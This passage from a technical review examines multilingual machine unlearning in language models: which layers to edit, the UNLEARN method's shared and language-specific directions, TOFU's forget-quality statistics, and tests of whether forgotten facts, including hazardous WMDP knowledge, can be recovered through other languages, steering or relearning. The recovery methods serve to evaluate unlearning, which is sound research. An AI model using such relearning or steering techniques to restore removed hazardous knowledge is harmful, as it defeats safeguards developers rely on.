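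MUTE's failure at layer 30 also doesn't prove that Xiang and colleagues' models changed in their middle layers. Their unlearning mainly taught the model to say "I don't know", which may be easier for late layers to learn than SimNPO's task of making one answer unlikely. Li and colleagues did not try refusal training. Refusal training that updates only the late layers, and a separate run that updates only the middle layers, would show which layers can learn to refuse.

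### Does it help to edit the layers that look up a fact?

Another way to choose layers, studied in English, is by where a model looks up a fact rather than where languages converge. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) used facts about which sport each of 1,567 athletes plays. The models had learned these facts in their original training, which makes them more realistic than implanted ones. The team trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the hidden states. The classifiers' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The team took the feed-forward parts of these layers to be where the lookup happens.

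The usual way to find important components is to test which ones affect the answer most. Guo and colleagues argue that this tends to pick out later components, which extract a fact the model has already looked up. To compare selection methods, they trained models to forget which athletes play basketball, updating only the components each method selected. They then tested the same facts in a multiple-choice format that the training had not used.

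| Components trained | Correct, original wording | Correct, multiple choice | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0% | 11% | 61% |
| The whole model | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| All feed-forward parts | 0% | 28% | 61% |
| Strongest effect on the answer (causal tracing) | 20% | 85% | 61% |
| Strongest effect on the answer (attribution patching) | 0% | 77% | 60% |
| Random components | 95% | 82% | 61% |

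When attribution patching determined where to edit, unlearning looked perfect on questions in their original wording, but the model still gave the old answer to 77% of the multiple-choice questions. Editing the lookup layers generalised much better, though training the whole model came fairly close. The choice of layers therefore mattered mainly because editing the wrong ones generalised poorly.

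A second experiment tested how easily the facts came back. The team trained models to assign 16 or 64 athletes to a wrong sport, retrained them on the true sports of half of these athletes, and tested the other half. This recovered about 20% of the forgotten facts after edits to the lookup layers and up to 63% after edits chosen by causal tracing. After the causal-tracing edits, classifiers could still read the true sport from the early layers in almost every case. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues note that editing the whole model, or even random components, was competitive with editing the lookup layers in the relearning test. For a second dataset of more varied facts, retraining recovered at most 7% whichever components they had edited, so the test could not show which method worked better.

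When MUTE edits layer 9, it may be acting just after the model has looked up the relevant fact. In Llama-3-8B, which is closely related to the Llama-3.1-8B that Li and colleagues used, the lookup of an athlete's sport is largely complete by layer 8. An edit to layer 9 could therefore scramble the result of the lookup without changing the weights that perform it. Chemistry questions may work differently, since many require more than recalling one fact, but this is another reason to doubt that forgetting at layer 9 means the knowledge has been removed. It is also unclear how well lookup edits carry over to other languages, because Guo and colleagues tested only English and most of the lookup layers come before the region where Li and colleagues found languages to be most alike.

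### Does it matter exactly which weights change?

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) questioned whether unlearning has to change the weights that store a fact. Those weights are normally unknown, so the team chose them in advance. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B on the TOFU authors in the retain set, then on those in the forget set. During the second step, they updated only a random 10% of the neurons' output vectors. They then unlearned the forget set in two ways, once by changing those same vectors and once by changing a different random 10%.

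Knowing the right vectors made no detectable difference. The team compared the two versions for four unlearning methods, including NPO, DPO and RMU, in both models and on two measures of the trade-off between forgetting and keeping. None of the 16 comparisons was close to statistically significant (all p > 0.3), and the wrong vectors sometimes did slightly better. The result also held without training through the output. When the team instead trained the feed-forward parts to imitate those of a model that had never learned the forget set, either set of vectors worked about equally well.

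Those measures show how well a model stops producing facts, but the experiment did not test whether the facts could be recovered. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) included such a test in *LACUNA*. They taught OLMo models the private details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and confined the resulting changes to predetermined weights scattered at random through all but the last two layers. They then scored how well unlearning methods find those weights by the probability that one of them shows more sign of editing than a weight outside the set, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, SimNPO scored 0.515, even though it suppressed the addresses almost completely. Gradient difference restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915.

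The team then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and asked each one about every forgotten person 200 times. The model with edits restricted to the correct weights leaked the fewest email addresses. For numerical details, SimNPO resisted just as well. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) also supports targeting the correct weights. Using *ConceptVectors*, a benchmark of concepts that researchers have traced to particular weights, it reports that existing methods barely change these weights, while directly deleting them removes the knowledge and makes the model less vulnerable to attacks.

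These findings are compatible with those of Lee, Hwang and colleagues. Changing any of many different sets of weights can stop a model from giving an answer, but the answer may be harder to recover if unlearning changes the weights that store it. The evidence for this difference in recovery is weaker, because Boglioni and colleagues compared different unlearning methods as well as different locations. The most direct test would apply one method to the weights that store the facts and, separately, to other weights, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues did, and then try to recover the facts.

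We can't learn much about depth from either experiment, because both spread the storage across the layers. A random tenth of the output vectors includes some from early, middle and late layers, so training can always use whichever depth works. In MUTE, by contrast, an edit to layer 30 could change only that layer. Unlearning may therefore depend a good deal on depth, even if many different weights will work at a suitable depth.

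## Can the part of a fact shared by all languages be removed directly?

Editing a whole layer to remove shared knowledge can also affect facts the model should keep, because the same layer handles both. One could instead find the directions in the weights that the model uses for a fact in every language, and remove only those. Lizzo and Heck (2024) developed a method of this kind for English in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*. In January 2026 they applied it to several languages in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, and reported that removing the shared directions made a model forget in every language at once.

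### How UNLEARN works

A weight matrix can be broken down into directions, called singular vectors, each with its own strength. A matrix with only a few such directions has low rank. UNLEARN assumes that a task occupies few directions in each layer, and it has three steps.

1. **Find the directions.** The researchers replace the model's weights with random ones and train on examples of the task, one layer at a time. They change only the attention matrices, and the training can use at most 16 directions in each. The result is a task matrix $T$ for each layer.
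2. **Separate them from other tasks.** From each direction $t$ of the task, they subtract its overlap with the directions $o_j$ of related tasks that the model should keep:

$$t' = t - \sum_j \frac{t \cdot o_j}{o_j \cdot o_j}\, o_j$$

3. **Remove what is left.** They rebuild a matrix $T'$ from the new directions and subtract it from the original weights, $W_{\text{new}} = W - T'$.

Suppose the weights had only two dimensions, the task to forget used the direction $(3, 4)$, and a task to keep used $(2, 0)$. The overlap is

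$$\frac{3 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 0}{2 \cdot 2 + 0 \cdot 0}\,(2, 0) = (3, 0)$$

which leaves $(0, 4)$. If the weights were $(5, 6)$, subtracting this would give $(5, 2)$. The first coordinate, which the other task relies on, stays the same.

UNLEARN subtracts a fixed amount, which could be too little or too much. The method is usually described as projecting the task out of the weights, but a true projection would remove everything along the vertical direction and leave $(5, 0)$.

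Lizzo and Heck first tried the method for removing whole skills from Llama 2 70B. Each cell in the table gives the score on the removed task, then the score on a related task that the model should still be able to do.

| Removed task, related task | Before | Without the separation step | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems, arithmetic | 0.48, 0.99 | 0.02, 0.63 | 0.09, 0.96 |
| Questions about stories, questions from web searches | 0.78, 0.68 | 0.12, 0.26 | 0.14, 0.63 |
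| Arithmetic, maths word problems | 0.99, 0.48 | 0.03, 0.09 | 0.83, 0.46 |

The separation step protects related skills well, and better than gradient ascent, which lowered the score on web-search questions to 0.42. The step fails in the last row because solving word problems takes arithmetic. If the task to forget used $(3, 0)$ in the example above, it would overlap entirely with the other task, leaving nothing to subtract.

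The method's use of random starting weights is puzzling. Two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same task in quite different ways, so there is no obvious reason for directions found in a randomised network to match those in the original model. The selective results in the table suggest that they do match to some extent, but Lizzo and Heck do not explain why.

### What it takes to pass TOFU's forgetting test

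For the multilingual experiments, Lizzo and Heck translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and made additional Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters. They used the split in which the model must forget 20 authors. Fluent reviewers checked 400 examples in each version and passed at least 93%, according to the same team's later paper, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*.

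To decide whether a model has forgotten, they used TOFU's measure of "forget quality". For each question about a forgotten author, Maini and colleagues compare the probability of a reworded correct answer with that of five similar but wrong answers:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of the wrong answers}}{\text{probability of the reworded correct answer}}$$

All these probabilities are adjusted for length. One invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction, and a wrong answer might say romance. If the model knows the fact, $R$ is low. Maini and colleagues then compare the values of $R$ from the unlearned model with those from a retain model, which never learned about the forgotten authors. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap $D$ between the two cumulative distributions (the share of questions with $R$ below a given value) and converts it into a p-value. With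 400 questions for each model, their formula becomes

$$p = 2\,e^{-400 D^2}.$$

A model passes if $p$ is above a threshold, so passing means only that the test found no clear difference.

The January paper says the comparison is with "the original model's outputs". If that meant the fine-tuned model before unlearning, a high p-value would show that nothing had changed. That cannot be the meaning, because the paper reports p-values around $10^{-15}$ for the fine-tuned models, and a model compared with itself would get 1. The later paper describes the comparison model as one trained only on the retain set, which agrees with TOFU's definition.

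The threshold also differs. Lizzo and Heck require $p > 0.1$, which they call the TOFU criterion, but Maini and colleagues refer to the common threshold of 0.05. The higher threshold is harder to pass and affects which methods succeed.

P-values are hard to compare, so the table below converts them back into gaps for Llama 3 8B after unlearning in English with UNLEARN. A gap of up to 8.7 percentage points passes at the 0.1 threshold.

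| Query language | Gap before | Gap after | p-value after | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29 points | 7.2 points | 0.257 | Yes |
| Italian | 31 | 7.2 | 0.249 | Yes |
| Spanish | 27 | 7.6 | 0.197 | Yes |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 26 | 7.8 | 0.174 | Yes |
| Hindi in its own script | 31 | 9.9 | 0.040 | No |

Two sets of 400 values drawn from the same distribution would typically differ by about 6 points by chance, so the passing results are close to the best one could expect. Hindi in its own script fails, but its result is close to the passing ones. Unlearning in English closed about two-thirds of its gap, much as it did for Hindi in Latin letters, which passes.

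The test result also depends on things other than knowledge of the facts. Maini and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B before any TOFU training with the retain model for this split, and it failed with a p-value of 0.0031. It had no information about the authors, so it perhaps failed because it had not learned the style of TOFU answers. A model that writes gibberish can pass, since it may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. To catch such cases, Maini and colleagues pair the test with a utility score, the harmonic mean of nine measures of how well the model answers questions about retained authors, real authors and the world. One measure near zero is enough to make the whole score low.

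Even an improved score can be misleading. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B and found that forget quality rose substantially while the model still repeated some of the original answers word for word. The metric missed this because it scores reworded answers, and forget quality was far worse when they used the original wording instead. They propose sampling answers from the unlearned and retain models and measuring how probable each model's answers are under the other. By that measure, many methods moved the model further from the retain model than it was before unlearning. The study did not include UNLEARN.

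### Removing the shared part, or one language's remainder

Lizzo and Heck applied the first two steps of UNLEARN to the forget set in each language separately. This gave them one set of directions for the facts in English, another for the same facts in Spanish, and so on. They treated the overlap as the part shared by all languages, $S$, and whatever was left in each language as its remainder, $R_\ell$:

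$$T_\ell = S + R_\ell, \qquad R_\ell \perp S$$

For example, if the direction for English were $(5, 1)$ and the direction for Spanish were $(5, -2)$, the shared part would be $(5, 0)$, leaving remainders of $(0, 1)$ for English and $(0, -2)$ for Spanish.

The papers give no formula for finding $S$, and the formula for separating tasks does not provide one by itself. In this example, the overlap of English with Spanish is about $(4.0, -1.6)$, and the overlap of Spanish with English is about $(4.4, 0.9)$. Neither equals $(5, 0)$, so the result depends on how the team combines the languages.

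They then removed each part in turn. Removing the shared part made the model pass the forgetting test in every language. When they removed one language's remainder, the model passed in that language, with a modest loss of utility, but showed little or no forgetting in the others.

Together, these results suggest that the model needs both the shared part and the English remainder to answer in English. If the remainder held a complete second copy of the facts, the model could still have answered in English after losing the shared part. Losing the remainder would have made no difference if the shared part were enough by itself. This is consistent with a shared lookup that has separate readers and writers for each language, where blocking any step stops the answer.

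A developer who unlearns a fact using only English data may change only the part of the fact specific to English. The model would then pass an English test as if the fact were gone, but the shared part would still be available in every other language. Removing the shared part deliberately requires a forget set in several languages, because the two parts can't be told apart using one language alone.

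The evidence for the two interventions is thin, however. The paper shows the results in a chart and gives no numbers in the text. Its abstract says that removing the shared part "harms all languages", while the main text says that all languages "retain strong model utility". Perhaps "harms" refers only to the forgotten facts. If it refers to general damage, every language could be affected even if the shared part of a fact had not been removed.

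*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identified features in Llama 3.2 1B that respond to all 15 languages it studied. Suppressing them caused this kind of general damage, making the model worse at predicting text in every language, to a similar degree. This even effect shows that the languages share something, but not that they share a particular set of facts.

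High utility would make general damage unlikely, because the utility score includes questions about the retained authors. Lizzo and Heck do not report removing random directions of the same size and strength, which would be a further check. They also removed about 400 facts at once, so the experiment cannot show that each fact has its own shared part. The shared directions might instead represent something all the forgotten authors have in common, or help the model recognise those authors without storing what it knows about them.

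### Does the script matter more than the language?

Writing Hindi in Latin letters changes the script but not the language, so it helps separate two explanations for weak transfer. The table gives p-values after unlearning in English with UNLEARN.

| Model | Language | Own script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Hindi | 0.040 | 0.174 |
| Aya 23 | Hindi | 0.040 | 0.149 |
| Llama 4 | Hindi | 0.085 | 0.095 |
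| Aya 23 | Chinese | 0.046 | 0.153 |
| Magistral | Chinese | 0.021 | 0.086 |

Forgetting is stronger in Latin letters in every row, although the difference almost disappears in Llama 4. Script also matters when the model unlearns in Hindi and is tested in English. In Llama 3, English is far from passing after unlearning in Hindi script (0.002) but just passes after unlearning in romanised Hindi (0.112). Translation errors are an unlikely cause, because reviewers found slightly more problems in the romanised versions than in the originals.

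Lizzo and Heck conclude that the facts lie mainly in a shared space of meaning and that script affects how easily unlearning reaches it. But the model may just be reacting to the spelling of author names, which is similar in romanised Hindi and English. Writing only the names in Latin letters and the rest in Hindi script would help to distinguish these explanations.

The models may also handle the two scripts differently for other reasons. Before unlearning, Llama 3 had a utility score of 0.53 in romanised Hindi and 0.41 in Hindi script. Llama 4 scored 0.40 in romanised Hindi and 0.47 in Hindi script, and the advantage of Latin letters in forgetting nearly vanished. Magistral doesn't fit this pattern, since its utility was much lower in romanised Chinese than in Chinese characters but forgetting was still stronger in the romanised version.

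UNLEARN also does damage that the forgetting test does not detect. In Llama 3, unlearning in English lowered the utility score by 3% in English but by 31% in Hindi script. Unlearning in Hindi script also lowered the English score by 31%, even though the model failed the forgetting test in English. The subtraction can evidently make the model less useful in a language without making it forget the chosen facts in that language.

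### Unlearning in several languages at once

If facts are stored in the overlap between languages, unlearning in several languages together should affect that overlap more reliably than unlearning in one. Lizzo and Heck tested this by unlearning in all languages but one and then asking questions in the language left out. The table compares their p-values with those from other approaches.

| Model and held-out language | Unlearned in English only | Unlearned in all the others | Unlearned in the language itself |
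|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, Hindi | 0.085 | 0.123 | 0.188 |
| Aya 23, Hindi | 0.040 | 0.201 | 0.194 |
| Magistral, Chinese | 0.021 | 0.141 | 0.181 |
| Llama 4, Spanish | 0.204 | 0.423 | 0.493 |
| Aya 23, Spanish | 0.248 | 0.165 | 0.272 |

In the first three rows, the held-out language fails after unlearning in English and passes after unlearning in all the others. Lizzo and Heck say that the improvement holds for every held-out language, but Spanish in Aya 23 is an exception. Differences between passing scores are weak evidence either way, because even a perfect method would produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

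Hindi and Chinese may not have been fully held out, because the combined training seems to have included their romanised versions. In Aya 23, romanised Hindi alone gave 0.178 for Hindi script, so the other languages may have added little. Some of the Magistral results are also uninformative. Before any unlearning, its p-values in English, Spanish and Italian were about 0.01, a gap of 11 points where 8.7 would pass, so unlearning needed to change very little to pass.

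The general finding agrees with what Xiang and colleagues found in Chinese after unlearning in three other languages. The agreement is more convincing because they used a different method and measured the answers directly. However, neither experiment separates the effect of the number of languages from the effect of the number of training examples.

*Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) uses a stricter design, which keeps Afrikaans and Spanish out of both the training that teaches the facts and the unlearning. Whatever a model knows of those facts in Afrikaans or Spanish must have spread from the other languages. This avoids the problem of separate copies, but enough knowledge has to spread for its loss to be measurable.

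### Is UNLEARN really the only method that works?

In Lizzo and Heck's results for Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, no method other than UNLEARN passes the forgetting test, even in English. This result depends on the threshold. FLAT, which adjusts the training loss using only the forget set, scored 0.084, 0.069 and 0.077 in English on the three models. It would pass on all three at a threshold of 0.05, with slightly higher utility than UNLEARN.

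UNLEARN's advantage is much larger across languages. After unlearning in English, UNLEARN reduced the gap for Spanish questions in Llama 3 from 27 points to 8, while FLAT left it at 26, and this result would hold at any threshold.

The other methods may not have been tested fairly, however. In Aya 23, applying gradient difference in English lowered the Spanish utility score from 0.52 to 0.06. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues saw far less damage from the same method in the related Aya-Expanse 8B. Their model had to forget only two authors instead of 20, and the measures differ, but such a large contrast suggests that the settings matter a good deal. UNLEARN's own results also contain an unexplained discrepancy. For Mixtral, questioned in English after unlearning in English, the January paper gives a p-value of 0.334 in one table and 0.215 in another, although both would pass.

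A baseline's poor result can also reflect weak unlearning more than differences between languages. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) taught a model facts in five languages and then applied gradient ascent in English. Scores on the forget set stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 in Chinese, German, Korean and Russian. But even in English, the stricter of the two scores fell only to 0.87, so there was little forgetting to transfer.

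Nobody outside the team seems to have replicated the two interventions. The closest independent evidence comes from knowledge editing, which replaces one fact with another. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) looked for neurons that support the same fact in English and Chinese in two older multilingual models. Editing these shared neurons changed the fact more often than editing those found in one language. In the Chinese data, the success rate was 213% higher in one model and 277% higher in the other. Editing the neurons for each language in turn did not reliably help, which suggests the shared neurons are more than a combination of two separate sets.

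Later work on editing suggests the same. *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024) found that a fact generally activates a common set of neurons whatever language it appears in, and reported the best results on two benchmarks from updating those neurons. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) suppressed and amplified such neurons, which changed how strongly models expressed the corresponding facts in various languages. A single edit to these neurons could change a fact in all the languages tested.

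These studies use a different technique to support the idea that a fact has a shared part that one can target directly. They are weaker evidence for removal, because an edit counts as successful when the model gives the new answer, even if some trace of the old one remains.

Other unlearning methods designed for several languages also seem to do better than general ones. *μ²-Bench* (2026) compares LingTea, a multilingual method, with methods not designed for multilingual unlearning. LingTea ranked first in 58 of 84 comparisons on the languages used for unlearning and in 72 of 84 on held-out languages. Its average lead over the strongest competitor was 15 points on the languages used for unlearning and 28 points on the held-out ones. The larger lead on held-out languages is what one would expect if LingTea changed something the languages share, but rankings of outputs cannot show where in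 the model the change took place.

UNLEARN is hard to compare with these alternatives because studies of unlearning across languages use different datasets and measures, as Bronec and Helcl (2026) point out in *Thesis Proposal*. They plan a common benchmark that combines real facts with invented personal data, starting with Czech, Slovak, Norwegian and Greek. Real facts would be a particularly useful test for UNLEARN, because teaching a model translations of the same question-answer pairs may produce an unusually neat overlap between languages.

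## How can one test whether the shared knowledge is gone?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer (1948), the model's parameters should look the same, apart from random variation in training, as they would if the true answer were 1949. Formally,

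$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ stands for the trained parameters, which depend on it, $U$ is the unlearning method, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A multilingual model uses the same parameters for all its languages, so a fact removed in this sense is gone from every language.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so experimenters try to recover the fact. A failed attempt rules out only the kinds of suppression that it would have undone. The table lists five tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

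| Test | What a failed recovery rules out | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in held-out languages and scripts | The model avoids the fact only in the language or script of the forget set | A block that affects every language |
| A question in one language, answered in another | The block affects only reading or only writing one language | A block on all answers, such as a general refusal |
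| Readout from the middle layers | The model finds the answer and loses it in the late layers | The fact is in the weights, but the question no longer triggers the lookup |
| Steering | One general signal suppresses all the forgotten facts | Different signals suppress different facts |
| Relearning | Practice on some forgotten facts would lift the suppression of the others | The model hides each fact separately |

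The readout is hard to place. It can find a fact that the model can't express in any language, but finding nothing proves little.

### Questions in new languages

*μ²-Bench* trained Gemma 3 12B on facts about invented people in English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans, then used LingTea, the multilingual method, to make it unlearn two of the people. It tested the model in four held-out languages, Spanish, Latvian, Chinese and Urdu. In these languages, the average probability of the correct answers about the two people fell from 0.56 to 0.26, but the model still answered 73% of the questions correctly (117 of 160), compared with 77% (123) before. Probabilities alone would have suggested that unlearning had carried over well. In Qwen2.5-7B it did carry over, as correct answers in the held-out languages fell from 43% to 18%.

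Averages for each language can also hide how much remains. Suppose a model knew forty facts and, after unlearning, can give twenty of them in English and twenty in French. If these are the same twenty, the other half are gone from both languages. If they are different, someone who speaks both languages can still get all forty. *Knowledge Beyond Language* distinguishes these cases with a persistence score for each pair of languages $a$ and $b$:

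$$ps(a, b) = \frac{\text{facts forgotten in } a \text{ but still answered in } b}{\text{facts forgotten in } a}$$

The score is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

That study keeps people's names in their English spelling even in Russian and Hebrew questions, so it can't rule out that the model merely reacts to the spelling.

### Replies in the wrong language

Before unlearning, Xiang and colleagues asked questions in one language and requested answers in another. Running the same test after unlearning would be more informative, because it could distinguish a block on reading English from a block on writing it.

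A model may also switch languages without being asked to. For *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang and colleagues taught Qwen2-7B facts about 40 invented people in five languages, then unlearned some of them in English with gradient difference. The model began to answer most questions in Chinese, whatever language they were in. To measure this, the team cut each reply into overlapping fragments of four different lengths and used software to detect the language of each fragment. Their N-Mix score is the percentage of fragments in a language other than that of the question, averaged over the four lengths:

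$$\text{N-Mix} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=3}^{6} \frac{100}{|S_n|}\sum_{s \in S_n} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{language of } s \neq \text{language of the question}\big]$$

where $S_n$ is the set of fragments of length $n$. The table compares two ways of scoring Qwen2's answers. Word overlap compares the reply with a reference answer in the language of the question. For the scores by meaning, ChatGPT judged whether the reply contains the same information.

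| Query language | N-Mix | Forgotten facts, word overlap | Forgotten facts, meaning | Retained facts, word overlap | Retained facts, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| English | 100 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| German | 100 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Korean | 96 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Russian | 100 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

The model kept nearly all of the facts it was supposed to retain, and a good part of those it was supposed to forget, when scored by meaning. Scoring by word overlap makes it seem to have forgotten everything in four languages, including what it was supposed to retain.

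Hwang and colleagues suggest that unlearning lowers the probability of the English words in an answer, and that the model can satisfy this objective by giving the same content in Chinese. In support, they found almost no language switching when they taught and unlearned the facts only in English, or when they unlearned them in all five languages (average N-Mix 0.40). Llama 3.1, taught in a different set of languages, answered English questions in Spanish instead. Their explanation doesn't fully account for why Qwen2 also used Chinese when asked in English about people whose facts it was meant to retain, since gradient difference kept training it to answer those questions in English.

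The experiment is also very small. All the scores for forgotten facts are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests 14 questions per language, seven about each of two people. Some questions are easy to guess because the dataset has only three religions, three levels of education and two genders. Random guessing from the lists of possible answers would score about 0.20, or about 0.27 if the first names revealed the gender. The scores of nine out of 14 in Chinese and Korean are well above that, but the five in Russian and six in English could be mostly luck.

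Word overlap is less of a problem if the model answers in the language of the question. Llama 2 hardly ever switched languages. By exact match, it scored 0.36 in English and 0.57 to 0.64 in the other languages on the facts it was supposed to forget. On the facts it was supposed to keep, it scored 0.87 in English and 0.98 to 1.00 in the other languages.

Sometimes only the crucial word changes language. In an example from *μ²-Bench*, the unlearned model answers an English question in English but writes the Spanish "lobos" where it used to write "wolves". A word-overlap score would count the rest of the sentence as a match but miss "lobos", which still reveals the fact.

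### Scoring by meaning, and translation

Scoring by meaning catches these leaks but depends on a second model, which may be stricter in some languages than in others. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore left their judge model out of the main comparison in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*. *Knowledge Beyond Language* translates every reply into English before judging it, but a translation error can change the score. Xiang and colleagues had native speakers check a sample of the scores in each language, which is the most direct way to find such errors.

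Translation can also change a question's meaning. Shao and colleagues give the example of "which city" becoming "where", so that a country would also be a correct answer. They therefore gave the translating model the English question and a structured record of the fact, including the expected answer type. They also wrote three rewordings of each question, since failure on one wording is weak evidence of forgetting.

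*μ²-Bench* checked its translations by turning them back into English and having people compare the two English versions. This catches changes in meaning, but the paper acknowledges that awkward phrasing may remain. A bad translation can look like forgetting if the experimenter tests the model only after unlearning. Comparing scores from before and after unlearning removes much of this problem, though a question the model could never answer still provides no information.

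### Looking inside the model

Readouts and steering require access to the model's internals, and a readout can miss knowledge that the model still has. Deeb and Roger point out that simple classifiers trained on the hidden states of RMU models don't reach high accuracy, yet carefully written prompts can still extract the supposedly unlearned knowledge. The WMDP team's finding that classifiers did little better than chance is therefore weaker evidence of removal than it seems.

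Steering can recover knowledge that a readout would miss, and did so for about half of the lost facts in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. However, it uses the same direction for every question.

### Relearning

Brief further training can undo more complicated forms of suppression, but if the model is then tested on the same facts it was trained on, it may simply have learned them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others, chosen so that knowing the first set doesn't help in guessing the second.

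They divided each set of facts into five groups of 157 multiple-choice questions. After unlearning all five, they retrained the model on four groups (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with a different test group. They measured

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

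Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They adjusted the strength of unlearning so that accuracy on other material fell by at most 5%. For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. These included the years of historical events, general knowledge, and hazardous knowledge from WMDP.

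The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because it doesn't subtract correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the model would still have recovered about 28 of the 35 points that reflect knowledge, or 80%.

The results differed for randomly generated birthdays, which the team had taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. So if the original model was close to perfect, a recovery rate below 35% means that retraining restored hardly any of the knowledge.

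Deeb and Roger also tested a model in which they had deliberately hidden the facts. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of the layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so whatever the first half had learned was still there. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%, about the same as for the birthdays the model was supposed to keep. Relearning can therefore expose suppression of facts about particular people. The experiment also shows that changing the second half of a model can suppress facts stored in the first, which Li and colleagues did not achieve by editing layer 30 alone.

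A failed attempt to recover the knowledge does not prove that it was removed. Deeb and Roger expect their test could miss facts that are hidden separately, for example each in a different layer. The attempt may also have failed because the attacker chose poor training settings. RepNoise, a method designed to make models hard to retrain, failed once Deeb and Roger had tried enough learning rates and training lengths.

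*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that training on harmless data with none of the target facts can also bring forgotten content back, and attributes this largely to syntax. It compares the unlearned model with a model retrained without the forgotten data. Without that comparison, an experimenter can't tell recovered facts from good guesses.

### A relearning test across languages

There seems to be no published version of this test that retrains a model in one language and checks the remaining facts in another. It would be fairly easy to build one from existing parts:

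1. Teach a model random, unrelated facts, such as birthdays, in English and Turkish, and unlearn a set of them in English.
2. Set aside the facts that the model can still give in either language, since those already prove suppression.
3. Retrain the model in Turkish on four-fifths of the remaining facts.
4. Ask about the last fifth in English, in Turkish, and in a language that played no part in the experiment.

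If training in Turkish brought back the English answers, the facts would have survived unlearning, and the training would have removed whatever blocked them. If only retraining in English brought the answers back, the facts would still be in the model, but blocked by something more specific to English. If neither worked, the facts might be gone, or each one might be blocked separately.

The experimenter would need to give a retain model the same Turkish training to see how much guessing contributes. They would also need to retrain the unlearned model in Turkish on people it was never meant to forget, to see whether practice in the language alone is enough to recover the facts. The test should be repeated with facts taught only in English, because a separate Turkish copy could otherwise supply the answers. If syntax drives recovery, retraining in a language with a very different sentence structure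 may bring back less, so a failure to recover facts between English and Turkish would be weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than a failure between English and German.

The 1% split of TOFU is too small for this test. Retraining on four-fifths of its forty facts would leave eight to test, so each answer would change the score by 12.5 percentage points. Deeb and Roger's two tests of 157 questions together have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. With TOFU, a model can also guess one fact about an author from another, such as a native language from a birthplace.

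### Is forgetting on one benchmark enough for privacy?

Lizzo and Heck argue in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* that privacy depends on whether someone can get the information by any route within a stated threat model, and that a benchmark tests only one route. They propose three levels of test. The first uses the original questions. The second keeps their meaning but changes their form, through rewording, translation or another script. The third covers deliberate attempts to recover the information, such as specially constructed prompts and relearning.

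Lizzo and Heck consider the objection that broad testing is expensive, which might make a fixed benchmark the only practical standard. They answer that a developer who tests only on a benchmark can claim only to have passed that benchmark. This is a fair limit on what developers may claim, but it doesn't settle how much testing is enough, and Lizzo and Heck accept that no amount can certify deletion.

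Some tests also take much more work than others. Translating forty questions takes little, while for retraining, Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates on two divisions of the data for each unlearned model. It would make sense to choose tests based on what a likely attacker could do. Someone who can only send the model questions can switch languages but cannot steer it. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone with the necessary hardware can steer or retrain the model, so passing only the first two levels offers little protection.

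Lizzo and Heck's evidence concerns the second level and is weaker than their conclusion. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 failed the forget-quality test in Hindi script, but that doesn't show that someone could retrieve a forgotten fact by asking in Hindi. Scoring the model's written answers would strengthen their case.

A model's refusals may show that it once had certain information, even if it doesn't reveal that information in any language. Bronec and Helcl point out that a model needs some knowledge of a person to refuse questions about that person in particular. They warn that such refusals may help an attacker work out whose data the model was trained on.

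### Do results for implanted facts apply to real ones?

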